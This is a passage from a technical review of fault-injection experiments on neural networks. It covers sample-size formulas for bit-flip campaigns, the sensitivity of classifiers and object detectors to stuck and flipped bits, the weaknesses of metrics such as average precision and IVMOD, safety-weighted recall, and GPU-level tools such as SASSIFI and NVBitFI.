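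For TensorFlow 2, which is organized around whole layers, Beyer and colleagues wrote a second tool, InjectTF2. It runs all images up to the chosen layer once and stores that layer's outputs. For each fault, it then corrupts a stored value and runs only the rest of the network. This saves a lot of time, but the stored values can take 100 gigabytes, and the 2020 version could not handle networks with parallel branches.

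The two kinds of fault also need different schedules. For weight faults, the tool injects one fault at a time and runs the whole image set with each. For activation faults, it can pick a new location for every image. In a batch of 64 images, each image can have its own activation fault, but all 64 share the same weight fault.

Experiments that inject faults into activations can be very large. Mahmoud and colleagues injected about 2,000 faults into each of the 26,560 feature maps of ResNet-50, more than 50 million in all, in 35.5 hours on one graphics processor. Injecting faults at this level slows inference moderately. Reagen and colleagues measured a slowdown of at most 3.5 times, compared with up to 488 times for tools that intercept individual instructions.

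### How many faults to inject

Ruospo and colleagues tested a version of LeNet with about 3.3 million 32-bit weights. Each bit can be stuck at 0 or at 1, which makes about 210 million possible faults. One inference took 47 milliseconds on their server, so running 37 images for every fault, one after another, would take more than eleven years.

They took a random sample of faults from each layer instead, using a standard formula for the sample size:

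n = N / (1 + e² (N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults in the layer, and e is the margin of error. The factor t corresponds to the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. The proportion p is the share of faults expected to cause a failure. Because p is not known in advance, it is set to 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample.

With a margin of one percentage point, t² p(1 − p) is 0.9604. LeNet's first layer has 153,600 possible faults, and the formula gives

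n = 153,600 / (1 + 0.0001 × 153,599 / 0.9604) ≈ 9,039

The largest layer has 205.5 million possible faults, over 1,000 times as many, yet the sample size n rises only to 9,604. For very large layers, n levels off at this value (0.9604 / 0.0001). For the same reason, an opinion poll needs hardly more respondents in a large country than in a small one.

A margin of error of one percentage point is adequate if 30% of faults are critical, but of little use if only 0.1% are. The margin shrinks when the measured rate is low. At a rate of 0.1% it would be about 0.06 points, so the true rate could still be anywhere from roughly 0.04% to 0.16%. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value would take about 384,000 injections.

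If none of the 9,604 faults is critical, the rate of critical faults could still be as high as about 0.03%, by the 3/n rule from the previous section. At that rate, LeNet's largest layer would have about 64,000 critical faults.

The formula also accounts only for the sampling of faults, so its margin of error applies only to the images tested. With 9,604 faults and 37 images, the campaign makes about 355,000 comparisons for one layer, but these are not independent trials, because a fault that corrupts the result for one image often does so for others. If one image in 20 on the road were unusually sensitive to faults, a random set of 37 images would have a 15% chance of containing none of them, and a set of seven a 70% chance, however many faults were injected.

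Running more images makes fault injection much slower. Ruospo and colleagues injected 37,684 faults into LeNet. Testing all of them would take about 18 hours with 37 images, and 205 days with the 10,000 images of the standard test set.

*ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) avoids part of the problem by counting every combination of parameter, bit and image as a member of the population. For ResNet-50, about 21,700 weight injections per class gave a margin of error of 0.87 points at 99% confidence. If the image and fault are drawn together at random, the margin covers both. But each fault is then tested on only one image, so the results do not show whether a typical critical fault harms the classification of half of all images or only a few. This distinction matters greatly for a permanent fault, as the comparison of LeNet and ResNet-18 in the previous section showed.

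### Stuck bits in LeNet and Tiny YOLO

Ruospo and colleagues published their study of permanent weight faults in 2019 and a fuller account in 2025. Besides LeNet, they tested Tiny YOLO, a small object detector, with about 112,000 faults across twelve layers and seven images.

For LeNet, a fault counted as unsafe if it changed the top label or shifted the confidence by more than 5%, the same rule as in the previous section. Tiny YOLO is a detector and can return several objects, so a fault there counted as unsafe if it changed the number of objects or their labels, or moved the box of the top-ranked object by more than 5%.

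All the unsafe outcomes came from faults in the exponent bits. Faults in the sign or fraction bits were masked or caused only small changes. This fits the 0.5 example in the first section, where only an exponent flip could produce an enormous number.

Few of the injected faults could do harm. A stored bit is already 0 or 1, so one of the two possible stuck-at faults at each position changes nothing. Exactly half of all possible faults are therefore masked by construction, and the unsafe percentages are half what flipping the same bits would give. Only a quarter of the bits are exponent bits, so about one in eight random faults, or 1,200 of 9,604 in a layer, would change an exponent bit.

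In LeNet the share of unsafe faults was about 50% higher in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones. In Tiny YOLO only the first convolutional layer stood out. The crowded picture of horses from the previous section had the most unsafe faults in every layer, and in the first layer the increase was about 10%.

Ruospo and colleagues conclude that complex images are more prone to mispredictions under permanent faults. The rule for unsafe outcomes may explain part of the difference, because a fault has more chances to cause one in a picture with many objects. If a fault had a 1% chance of removing any given object, independently of the others, it would change the object count in 1% of pictures with one object and in nearly 8% of pictures with eight. Seven images are too few to separate this effect from a real difference in difficulty. The researchers also warn that results do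 not generalize between networks, and that even updating a network's weights could change its assessment.

### Which bits and which layers

In 2017, Li and colleagues simulated the datapath of an accelerator and injected 3,000 transient faults per latch into four classifiers, each in several number formats. In floating point, only faults in the high exponent bits were likely to change the top label. Fixed point puts a set number of bits before the binary point and the rest after it, and only faults in the bits before the point were likely to change the label.

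Whether a fault changed the label depended most on how far it moved the value. In AlexNet with 16-bit floating point, 80% of the corrupted values that changed the label lay outside their layer's normal range, compared with 9.67% of the harmless ones. Protections that restrict activations to their normal range rely on this difference.

Researchers agree much less about which layers are the most sensitive.

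| Campaign | Kind of fault | Where faults did most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, AlexNet and CaffeNet | Transient, datapath | Later layers, especially the fully connected ones |
| Ruospo and colleagues, LeNet | Permanent, weights | Convolutional layers |
| Beyer and colleagues, VGG16 and VGG19 | Transient, activations | First pooling layers |
| Beyer and colleagues, small traffic-sign classifier | Transient, activations | Last layer |

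The kind of fault explains some of the disagreement. One bad weight can corrupt a whole feature map in a convolutional layer, whereas a fully connected layer uses each weight only once per image. A bad activation, however, reaches every output of a fully connected layer. Weight faults should therefore tend to be worse in convolutional layers, and faults in individual activations worse in fully connected ones, as Li et al. and Ruospo et al. found.

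A network's design also affects its sensitivity to faults. AlexNet and its close relative CaffeNet were resistant in their first two layers because each of those layers ends by normalizing every value against its neighbours. NiN, which has neither this normalization nor fully connected layers, was about equally sensitive throughout.

Sensitivity can even depend on how a programmer has written a layer. Beyer and colleagues injected bit flips into the additions, subtractions and multiplications of a traffic-sign classifier, and flips in the additions lowered its accuracy most. They had expected multiplications to matter more. The likely reason is the activation function, which the software computes as

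output = ReLU(x) + 0.5 × a × (x − |x|)

where a is a learned number. An error in the addition goes straight into the layer's output. The software multiplies an error in the subtraction by 0.5 and by a before adding it, so if a were 0.25, only an eighth of the error would remain. A designer who wrote the same function differently would get another ranking of operations.

Beyer and colleagues also scored a second traffic-sign classifier under faults, against both the golden run and the ground truth. Its accuracy was higher against the golden run, because the fault-free network's outputs match the golden run on every image but match the labels on only about 96%.

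### Many flips at once

A memory chip running at low voltage can have many unreliable cells at once. Reagen and colleagues therefore corrupted a chosen fraction of all weight bits (the bit error rate) and raised it until accuracy fell. They tested six networks, five for images and one for spoken digits.

When all the networks used the same 16-bit format, the highest bit-flip rate that caused no loss of accuracy ranged from 4 × 10^−9 for VGG16, a large image classifier, to 6 × 10^−6 for a small network that reads handwritten digits. Most of this 1,500-fold difference comes from the networks' sizes. VGG16 has about 135 million weights, or 2.2 billion bits, so its limit corresponds to roughly nine flipped bits. The digit network has about 600,000 weights, so its limit corresponds to about 58 flipped bits, six or seven times as many.

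The average over many random patterns of flips can mislead because a few bad patterns can pull it up. At a bit error rate of one in 1,000, the digit network misclassified an average of 12.2% of images over 100 patterns, but the median was 6.8%. Activations tolerated error rates up to 50 times as high as weights did, and within a single network some layers were up to 2,781 times as tolerant as others.

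Reagen and colleagues also compared their simulation with a real chip, which few software campaigns do. They lowered the supply voltage of the memory that held the weights of a small digit classifier, counted the bit errors and measured how many digits the chip misread. With the same number of errors placed at random, the simulation differed from the chip by 12% on average. This supports the method for low-voltage weight memory, but the test did not include faults in activations or arithmetic units.

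### Number formats and newer networks

The choice of number format can affect the error rate more than the choice of network. In 2017, Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats. One has 21 bits before the binary point and can represent values up to about two million, while the other has five and can represent values up to 32. In AlexNet, 7.19% of faults changed the top label in the format with the larger range, 240 times as many as in the other. Ordinary 32-bit floating point was in between, at 0.38%.

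Fault-free activations in AlexNet's first layer reach a magnitude of nearly 700, so a narrow format that stops at 32 would clip some of them even without hardware faults. The golden run in that format clips them too, so comparing it with the faulty run does not reveal the clipping. Only a test against the ground truth can show whether the format has made the fault-free network less accurate. Reagen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only formats that caused no loss of accuracy. Among these, the smallest format that worked for one digit classifier tolerated ten times as many bit errors as the common 16-bit format.

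For 8-bit integers, Li and colleagues collected estimates in their 2025 retrospective, alongside their own results for floating point.

| Network | Format | Faults that changed the output |
|---|---|---|
| NiN | 32-bit floating point | 1.62% |
| NiN | 16-bit floating point | 0.28% |
| AlexNet | 32-bit floating point | 0.38% |
| AlexNet | 16-bit floating point | 0.32% |
| AlexNet | 8-bit integer | 0.80% |
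| ShuffleNet | 8-bit integer | 0.70% |
| SqueezeNet | 8-bit integer | 0.35% |
| GoogleNet | 8-bit integer | 0.30% |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit integer | 0.25% |
| VGG19 | 8-bit integer | 0.15% |

AlexNet seems to do worse with 8-bit integers than with floating point, even though an integer cannot become astronomically large. One reason may be that the top bit is one of eight in an integer but one of 32 in a floating-point number, so a random flip is more likely to hit it. However, an 8-bit value also has fewer bits for a particle to hit. Multiplying each rate by the number of bits gives 0.064 for the integer and 0.12 for the 32-bit number, so the integer comes out about twice as safe per stored value. The comparison is rough because the integer experiments corrupted activations directly, while the floating-point ones flipped bits in simulated latches and buffers.

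None of these campaigns tested BF16. It has eight exponent bits, like the 32-bit format, so the 32-bit results are probably a better guide to its behavior than the half-precision results. Exponent bits make up half of BF16, compared with a quarter of the 32-bit format, so a random bit flip is twice as likely to hit an exponent bit in BF16.

The 2026 experiments by Cano-Páez and colleagues cover more recent classifiers, including compact ones for small devices. They converted a random parameter to a 16-bit fixed-point number, flipped one bit, converted it back and ran an image that the fault-free network had classified correctly. They were collecting examples to train an error detector and do not give an overall error rate, but their counts allow a rough estimate. For ResNet-50, they made an average of about 21,700 weight injections per class and collected 400 misclassifications for each.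 If they stopped as soon as they reached 400, about 1.8% of the flips changed a correct answer. The same calculation gives 1.2% for MobileNetV3, 1.4% for ShuffleNetV2, 2.2% for EfficientNetV2 and 5.3% for MNASNet.

These newer networks are thus not obviously sturdier than the ones from 2017, though they can't be compared directly because the fault types and number formats differ. Cano-Páez and colleagues expected faults in biases, the constants added to each sum, to be more dangerous than faults in weights. By the same rough estimate, they were more dangerous in three of the five networks.

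### Random, exhaustive and guided search

An exhaustive campaign injects every fault, so it has no sampling error over faults. The LeNet example shows why such campaigns are rarely practical, and even their results cover only the images tested.

Random sampling is practical and gives an unbiased estimate of how common critical faults are, but most injections hit harmless bits. Mahmoud and colleagues get more information from each injection by recording how much the fault changes the network's loss, which measures how far the scores are from the correct answer. The loss changes even when the label stays the same. In ResNet-50, they found nearly the same pattern of vulnerability across feature maps with 256 injections per map as with 2,048. The change in loss is useful for comparing parts of a network, but it does not measure how often the label changes.

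Guided search uses knowledge about the network to find dangerous faults with fewer injections. *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) relies on the observation that many computations in machine learning are monotonic, or nearly so, meaning that a larger input error produces a larger output error. A simplified version of the search sorts the bits of a 16-bit value by how much flipping each would change the value, then flips the eighth. If that does no harm, the seven smaller bits should be harmless too, and the search moves to the larger ones. If it does harm, all the larger bits should also be critical, and the search moves to the smaller ones. This finds the boundary between harmless and critical bits in at most five injections, whereas testing every bit would take 16. BinFI identified 99.56% of the critical bits, and 99.63% of the bits it marked as critical were correctly marked.

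Such a search can also measure overall resilience, because finding the boundary classifies every bit of a value, but only if it covers all the values or a random sample of them. Other guided searches look only for the worst cases. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) reports that a guided search in driving simulations found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. These faults are valuable for testing a protection, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a random fault is to be critical, because the search selected them for being dangerous.

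An engineer can combine the efficiency of guided search with a usable error rate by sampling the dangerous bits more heavily and correcting for it afterwards:

rate = Σ (share of all possible faults in a group × critical rate in that group)

Suppose that 400 of 10,000 random flips in the exponent bits of a 32-bit network are critical, and that none of 1,000 flips in the other bits are. Exponent bits make up a quarter of all bits, so they contribute 0.25 × 4%, or 1%, to the overall rate. By the rule of 3/n, the other bits contribute between zero and 0.75 × 0.3%. The overall rate is therefore between about 1.0% and 1.2%. Pooling the samples without weighting each group by its share of the bits would give 400 in 11,000, or 3.6%.

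The same correction applies when averaging results across layers. Ruospo and colleagues injected roughly equal numbers of faults into each layer of LeNet, although one layer holds 98% of the network's weights. In a plain average over the four layers, that layer would account for 25% of the result.

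## Software experiments on object detectors

A single fault can remove some of an object detector's boxes, add others and leave the rest intact, whereas in an image classifier it either changes the top label or does not. Passarello (2023), in *A novel approach for error modeling in a Cross-Layer Reliability Analysis*, gives two examples of corrupted output. In one, the network detects a person who is not there, which would make a car brake for no reason. In the other, it misses an oncoming car, so the braking may come too late.

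### Choosing a criterion

One way to judge a fault's effect on a detector is to compare the faulty boxes with those from the fault-free (golden) run, which reveals every change and needs no labels. Ruospo and colleagues did this for Tiny YOLO. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) reports "retention", the share of the baseline run's objects that a detector still finds under faults. The least stable of its models, YOLOv10s, kept about 89% on average. The study seems to have corrupted the camera images rather than the computation, so its figures do not apply to bit flips, though the measure could be used for them. Retention does not count false boxes that faults add, so a detector that kept all its original boxes and gained 300 false ones would score 100%.

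Only the ground truth shows whether a lost box was a real pedestrian or a ghost that the network had invented on healthy hardware.

Whether one counts boxes or images also matters. At 30 frames a second, a count of 300 ghost boxes could mean 300 in one frame, which disturb a car for a thirtieth of a second, or one in each of 300 frames, which disturb it for ten seconds.

### Why average precision misleads

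Qutub and colleagues tested three detectors, YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, in 32-bit floating point. They used 1,000 images from each of three datasets: COCO (everyday scenes), KITTI and Lyft (both street scenes recorded from cars). They injected 50,000 random, transient single-bit flips into the convolutional layers, treating activations and weights separately.

Detector benchmarks normally use average precision (AP). For each class, the software pools the predicted boxes from all images, sorts them by confidence and marks each in turn as a true or false positive. After each box, it calculates precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of all real objects found so far. The AP for that class is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and the overall score is the mean over the classes. AP50 is AP calculated with an IoU threshold of 0.5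 for a match.

Average precision (AP) is calculated by pooling the detections from all images and sorting them by confidence, so a fault in one image can sharply lower the score for the whole test set. Suppose a test set has 100 images with one pedestrian each, and a fault-free detector finds 90 of them with no false detections, for an AP of 90%. A fault in one image then adds 100 false detections, all with higher confidence than any correct box, so they come first in the sorted list. The 90th correct box is now 190th in the list, where precision is 90/190, or 47.4%. Precision is lower earlier in the list, but the usual calculation replaces those lower values with the best precision reached further down. Precision therefore counts as 47.4% at every recall up to 90%, and AP is 0.9 × 0.474, or 43%.

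| Effect of the faults | Corrupted images | AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 100 | 90% |
| 100 high-confidence ghosts in one image | 1 of 100 | 43% |
| One high-confidence ghost in every image | 100 of 100 | 43% |
| One ghost in every image, with lower confidence than any correct box | 100 of 100 | 90% |
| One more pedestrian missed | 1 of 100 | 89% |

The same distortion appeared in the experiment. Weight faults cut YOLOv3's AP50 on KITTI from 89.4% to 34.4%, although they corrupted the results for only about 3% of the images. In those images, the faults raised the average confidence of the boxes from 0.52 to 1.00, which put the false detections at the top of the ranking. Rare classes were especially susceptible, and AP gives a rare class the same weight as a common one.

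For Faster R-CNN, AP instead understated the effect of faults. Activation faults on KITTI changed its AP50 by less than 0.1%, yet 0.7% of the images lost an average of a third of their correct detections. These losses make up only about 0.2% of all correct detections, which is too little to show in a score pooled over all images.

### Counting corrupted images

Qutub and colleagues propose to measure how often an image is corrupted and how badly as two separate things. For the first they define the image-wise vulnerability metric for object detection (IVMOD), in two versions:

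IVMOD_SDC = (1/N) × Σ [(FP or FN differs from the golden run) and no infinite or invalid value]

IVMOD_DUE = (1/N) × Σ [an infinite or invalid value appears]

N is the number of inferences, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives in one image. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. Confidence does not affect the result once a box has passed the detector's own filter. The experimenter can also relax class matching, since an object's position often matters more for safety than its exact class.

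By this measure, between 0.4% and 1.8% of activation faults and between 1.5% and 4.2% of weight faults caused a silent corruption. Faster R-CNN had the lowest rates, at 0.4% to 0.7% for activations and 1.5% to 1.8% for weights. In YOLOv3, about 0.9% of activation faults produced an infinite or invalid value. Activation faults rarely did so in the other two networks, and weight faults rarely did so in any of the three. With 50,000 injections, even a rate of 0.4% corresponds to about 200 events, so the choice of faults adds only about 0.06 percentage points of uncertainty, which is less than the choice of images adds.

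IVMOD also has weaknesses, such as counting some improvements as corruptions. If the fault-free network detects a car but misses a cyclist, and a fault makes it detect both, IVMOD counts a corruption because the number of false negatives has changed from one to zero. Qutub and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider the effect of such improvements on their severity figures minor.

If the fault-free network detects a car but misses a cyclist, and a fault makes it detect the cyclist but miss the car, there is one false negative in both runs, so IVMOD records no change. It also records no change when a fault moves a false detection from the pavement into the lane ahead, or shifts a box so that its IoU with the object drops from 0.95 to 0.55.

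Such cancellations probably have little effect on the published rates for YOLOv3, because a typical corruption adds dozens of boxes and the counts are unlikely to balance. They would matter more for milder errors, such as those that remain after a protection has removed the huge values. An experimenter can avoid the problem by matching the boxes from the faulty run to those from the fault-free run, checking every lost or new box against the labels, and counting lost objects, new ghosts, repaired misses and removed ghosts separately.

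### How bad a corrupted image is

Qutub and colleagues measured severity by averaging several quantities over the images with a silent corruption. These included the number of added ghosts, the share of correct detections lost, and how the area that all boxes together covered compared with that in the golden run. Each cell below gives the result for activation faults first, then for weight faults.

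| Detector and dataset | Ghosts added | Correct detections lost | Share of image newly covered | Share of detected area lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 333 / 198 | 42% / 23% | 37% / 40% | 4% / 15% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 36 / 59 | 41% / 22% | 63% / 81% | 5% / 3% |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | 174 / 145 | 47% / 21% | 60% / 79% | 5% / 7% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 33 / 7 | 16% / 4% | 1% / 2% | 53% / 42% |
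| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0 / 0 | 25% / 10% | 2% / 0% | 41% / 78% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0 / 0 | 33% / 30% | 0% / 0% | 40% / 86% |

Faults make YOLOv3 fill the image with false boxes, while Faster R-CNN adds almost none but misses real objects. The number of false boxes does not reliably indicate how much of the image they cover. On COCO, YOLOv3 produced 333 false boxes that covered 37% of the image. On KITTI it produced only 36, but they covered 63%, because activation faults made the average box about 15 times as large as on COCO.

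Under activation faults, YOLOv3 also lost more than 40% of its correct detections but only about 5% of the area it had marked as occupied, probably because a ghost detection often lies on top of the missing object. The space still counts as occupied, so software that plans a path through free space would stop the car. After a corruption in Faster R-CNN, the missing object's space looks free and the car may drive on, yet Faster R-CNN would rank as the safer network by IVMOD alone.

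The area figures for Faster R-CNN need some caution. On KITTI, weight faults removed 30% of the correct detections but 86% of the detected area. The average box size hardly changed, so the difference doesn't seem to come from losing mostly large objects.

Severity also depended on which bit flipped. Flips in the three highest exponent bits caused most of the ghosts from activation faults. Weight faults caused ghosts almost only when they flipped the top exponent bit, because trained weights are close to zero.

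### Ghosts and misses that persist in video

A ghost that lasts for a single frame may do no harm, because the software that tracks objects from a detector's output can smooth out brief errors. Qutub and colleagues therefore also tested permanent faults on video. They ran YOLOv3 on 126 consecutive front-camera frames from the Lyft dataset, about four seconds at the stated 30 frames per second. They repeated the run with each of 1,000 stuck bits, again testing activations and weights separately. To save time, they used only exponent bits stuck at 1, because other changes had shown no effect in the transient tests, and scaled the results to all 32 bits.

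The researchers compared the faulty and fault-free runs pixel by pixel. A pixel belongs to a ghost if only the faulty run covers it with a box, and to a miss if only the fault-free run does. A ghost or miss pixel counts as persistent if it has that label in at least 10 of the last 15 frames. Fifteen frames last half a second, which the researchers take as the critical time for reacting to a persistent false target. Because objects move, a pixel that falls short of 10 frames can still qualify if the tracker finds enough occupied frames within 50 pixels of it.

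Stuck bits produced a persistent ghost in 1.8% of cases when they were in activations and 3.0% when they were in weights. Excluding ghosts that covered less than 15% of the image lowers these rates to 0.9% and 2.9%. Ghosts from weight faults were thus nearly always large, covering more than 80% of the image on average.

The top exponent bit accounts for almost the whole rate for weights. A weight with that bit stuck at 1 had a 96% chance of causing a persistent ghost. Since it is one of 32 bits, it contributes 3.0 percentage points (96% of 1/32) to the rate. The rate covers only bits stuck at 1. If bits are equally likely to stick at 0, which does no harm here, the rate for all stuck bits is half as high.

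Persistent misses were much rarer, though in bad cases about 63% of the area of the correctly detected objects disappeared. The method may understate misses because, when ghosts cover four fifths of the image, most missing objects lie under a ghost and their pixels do not count as lost. The tracker also bridges short gaps in a ghost but not in a miss.

This comparison uses locations instead of counts, so it would catch a fault that swaps one object for another. It would also record a ghost wherever a fault made the network find a real object that the fault-free run had missed. The researchers consider the fault-free network's errors negligible here, at under 1% of the area in their examples. A larger limitation is that all the results come from one detector on one short drive.

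### Transformer-based detectors

Many newer detectors contain attention layers, which compute the value at each position as a weighted mix of values from other positions. A corrupted value can therefore reach distant parts of an image in one step, whereas a convolution spreads it only to neighbouring positions. Some of the same Intel researchers looked for this effect in *Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024), comparing two transformer-based detectors, DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR, with two convolutional ones, YOLOv3 and SSD, in about 3.3 million inferences on three datasets. They used PyTorchALFI, an extension of PyTorchFI for large campaigns, described in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023).

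Without protection, a single bit flip corrupted the result in up to about 6% of inferences. Syed and colleagues flipped only the sign and exponent bits, nine of the 32, and counted infinite and invalid values as well as silent corruptions, so this rate is not directly comparable with the lower 2022 rates. If flips in the other 23 bits have no effect, the rate for a random bit is up to about 1.7%, which is within the 2022 range. Weight faults lowered DINO-DETR's AP50 on KITTI from 86.9% to 81.6%, a far smaller drop than YOLOv3's.

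Syed and colleagues conclude that transformers are more resilient than convolutional networks and preferable where robustness to bit flips matters. Their layer-by-layer comparison suggests only that attention layers tolerate faults better than convolutional layers, because they injected faults into the linear layers of the transformers' attention blocks and into the convolutional layers of the other two detectors. DINO-DETR also has a convolutional part, a ResNet-50 that processes the image before the attention blocks do, and a fault there would still affect the final boxes. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a whole transformer-based detector tolerates faults better.

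In the transformers, the same kinds of layer were vulnerable on all three datasets, while the convolutional networks showed no clear pattern. If this holds more widely, engineers could retrain a transformer on new images without repeating the whole search for vulnerable layers.

### Segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel rather than returning a list of objects, so a critical error needs another definition. *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Iurada, Cavagnero and colleagues, 2024) sorts the outcomes into four groups. A fault is masked if the raw output is identical, and has no impact if the raw output differs but every pixel keeps its class. It is tolerable if less than 1% of the pixels are affected and no class appears or disappears, and critical otherwise.

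Iurada and colleagues tested DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network, on two sets of street scenes. Without protection, 19.2% of the faults were critical on GTA5, a set of synthetic images, and 23.1% on Cityscapes, a set of photographs. These rates are several times those for detectors, mainly because the faults are larger. To imitate patterns seen in neutron-beam experiments, they multiplied whole stripes or blocks of a feature map by a random number instead of flipping a bit. The rates exclude faults that never corrupt a feature map.

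The 1% rule can miss a serious error. A Cityscapes image has 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so 1% is almost 21,000 pixels, which is more than a pedestrian 100 pixels wide and 200 tall takes up. If a fault erases this pedestrian while another one remains visible elsewhere, the class "person" has not disappeared and the fault counts as tolerable. Conversely, a single stray pixel of a new class makes a fault count as critical.

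Iurada and colleagues also report the mean IoU, which measures the overlap between predicted and true pixels for each class and averages it over the classes. On Cityscapes it fell 21 points, from 72.6% to 51.6%. If every critical fault had reduced its image's score to zero and the other images had kept their scores, an average over images would have fallen by only about 17 points. The extra loss probably arises because the usual calculation pools the pixels of all images before averaging over classes. A few images full of false "person" pixels can then greatly lower the score of a class that normally covers few pixels, much as a burst of ghost detections lowers AP.

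Few studies have examined bit flips in segmentation networks. In *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) flip single bits in the parameters of these networks, using both 32-bit floating-point and 8-bit integer versions. They note that most published studies deal with classification, and that theoretical methods for predicting vulnerability in classifiers are not easily applied to segmentation.

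### Weighting errors by danger

Under all these criteria, missing a pedestrian ten metres ahead counts no more than missing one who appears the same size in the image but is walking away from the road. Several metrics try to correct this. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) introduces the object criticality model, which uses an object's distance from the vehicle, the closest the two would come on their present courses, and the time until then. According to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), each factor gives a score, and the object's weight is a linear combination of the three scores.

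These weights can be used to calculate a safety-weighted recall, which is essentially the total weight of the objects found divided by the total weight of all real objects. If three real objects have weights of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1, a fault that makes the detector miss the object weighted 0.1 lowers the weighted recall from 100% to 93%, while a fault that makes it miss the object weighted 1.0 lowers it to 29%. Ordinary recall is 67% in both cases.

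Other metrics use similar factors. *EPSM* (2025) combines the time to collision with the severity of the collision a missed object might cause. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats an object as critical if it is closer than a calculated safe distance, and estimates the effect of a crash from its type, such as head-on or rear-end. For 3D detectors, *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) starts from a safety specification that divides the space around the vehicle by criticality.

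Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether such weights give sensible results when a detector's output is badly wrong. They added and deleted boxes in the output of a 3D detector that works on laser scans, which imitates the result of a fault without corrupting the computation. They compared the object criticality model with planning KL-divergence (PKL). PKL measures how far the vehicle's predicted path diverges when a path planner receives the detected objects instead of the real ones, and zero means no difference.

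In one scene, a car turns right at a junction while two others pass in front of it. When the researchers deleted the nearest car from one detector's output, safety-weighted recall fell from 0.998 to 0.720, as it should, but PKL improved slightly, from 3.67 to 3.31. The detector had made other errors in the scene, and the deletion presumably happened to bring the planned path closer to the right one. Adding a ghost raised this detector's PKL only to 5.17, but raised another's from 0.68 to 20.74, probably because that detector had already reported two ghosts in front of the car.

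The two metrics agreed only weakly over 739 scenes with deleted cars. Their rank correlation was 0.33, where 1 would mean the same ranking, though it rose to 0.60 in scenes with at most four cars. PKL reacted more strongly to ghosts, and the criticality model to misses. Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using both.

Their artificial errors were mild compared with those from bit flips. They added at most three car-sized ghost objects per scene in the main tests, whereas one bit flip in YOLOv3 can add hundreds of boxes with a confidence near 1. To apply the weights to hardware faults, an experimenter could save the boxes from the golden and faulty runs of a bit-flip campaign and calculate the weighted recall for both on each image. A fault that swaps a nearby car for a distant cyclist, which IVMOD does not detect, would then appear as a large drop in weighted recall. Reporting how many images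 have a large drop is better than reporting the average drop, which would again combine how often faults do harm with how much harm they do.

The calculation needs the distance and speed of every real object. A driving simulator or a dataset with 3D labels can provide these, but COCO cannot. Ghosts are harder to weight because they have no true distance or speed. A 3D detector at least reports a position for each ghost, while a detector such as YOLOv3 returns only a 2D bounding box.

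## Processor-level injection and particle-beam experiments

The software experiments described so far corrupt values that a programmer can access, such as weights and activations. A processor also holds values that a neural-network library does not expose, including memory addresses, loop counters, partial sums and the state of the scheduling circuits. A particle strike can corrupt any of these, so flipping a bit in an activation may not reproduce the effects of a real fault well. Three methods introduce faults closer to the hardware.

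| Method | What the experimenter controls | What the experimenter observes | Source of the golden output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting instructions or registers on a real GPU | Instruction, thread, register and bit | Outputs, crashes and hangs, plus any intermediate results the program saves | The same program on the same GPU without injection | Slow runs, and tools tied to certain chips and drivers |
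| Simulating the circuit | Storage element or signal, and clock cycle | Every signal in the design | A simulation of the same input without a fault | Very long simulations and access to the chip's design files |
| Exposing a running chip to neutrons | Beam intensity, exposed area, program and input | Wrong outputs, crashes and hangs | Outputs saved from runs with the beam off | Time at one of a few beam facilities |

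### Corrupting instructions and registers

A GPU runs a program as thousands of parallel threads, each with its own registers (small storage cells for the numbers in use). Threads run in groups of 32, called warps, that execute the same instruction at the same time on different data. The GPU distributes warps over its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with a scheduler and a shared memory through which threads exchange data.

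SASSIFI and NVBitFI, two fault injectors from Nvidia, insert machine instructions into a GPU program. When the program reaches the instruction chosen for the fault, the inserted code overwrites that instruction's result in its register, and the program continues with the wrong value. SASSIFI adds its code when the program is compiled, while NVBitFI adds it as the program runs and needs no source code.

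Processor-level injection can slow inference severely. In *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors* (2022), Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues report that one run of YOLOv3 took more than 15 minutes under SASSIFI, compared with about 0.06 seconds for an ordinary run in another framework. Injection tools also need updating for new hardware and drivers. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports that NVBitFI did not work with a newer driver, so the researchers wrote their own injector to flip bits in the 8-bit matrix units of a Hopper GPU.

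The level at which a fault enters strongly affects the result. Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech (2018), in *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor to evaluate object detection reliability in GPUs*, tested two pedestrian detectors, YOLO and histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), on an Nvidia K20 GPU. HOG is an older method that uses no neural network. With the fault injector SASSIFI, they injected at least 5,000 faults into registers and another 5,000 into instruction outputs.

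In YOLO, about 74% of register faults crashed the program, compared with about 12% of faults in instruction outputs. Many registers hold indices and memory addresses, and a wrong address can make the program access memory it isn't allowed to use. An injector that changes only weights and activations misses nearly all such crashes. Silent errors were more common after faults in instruction outputs, because later instructions almost always use those outputs, while a register may hold a value that the program no longer needs.

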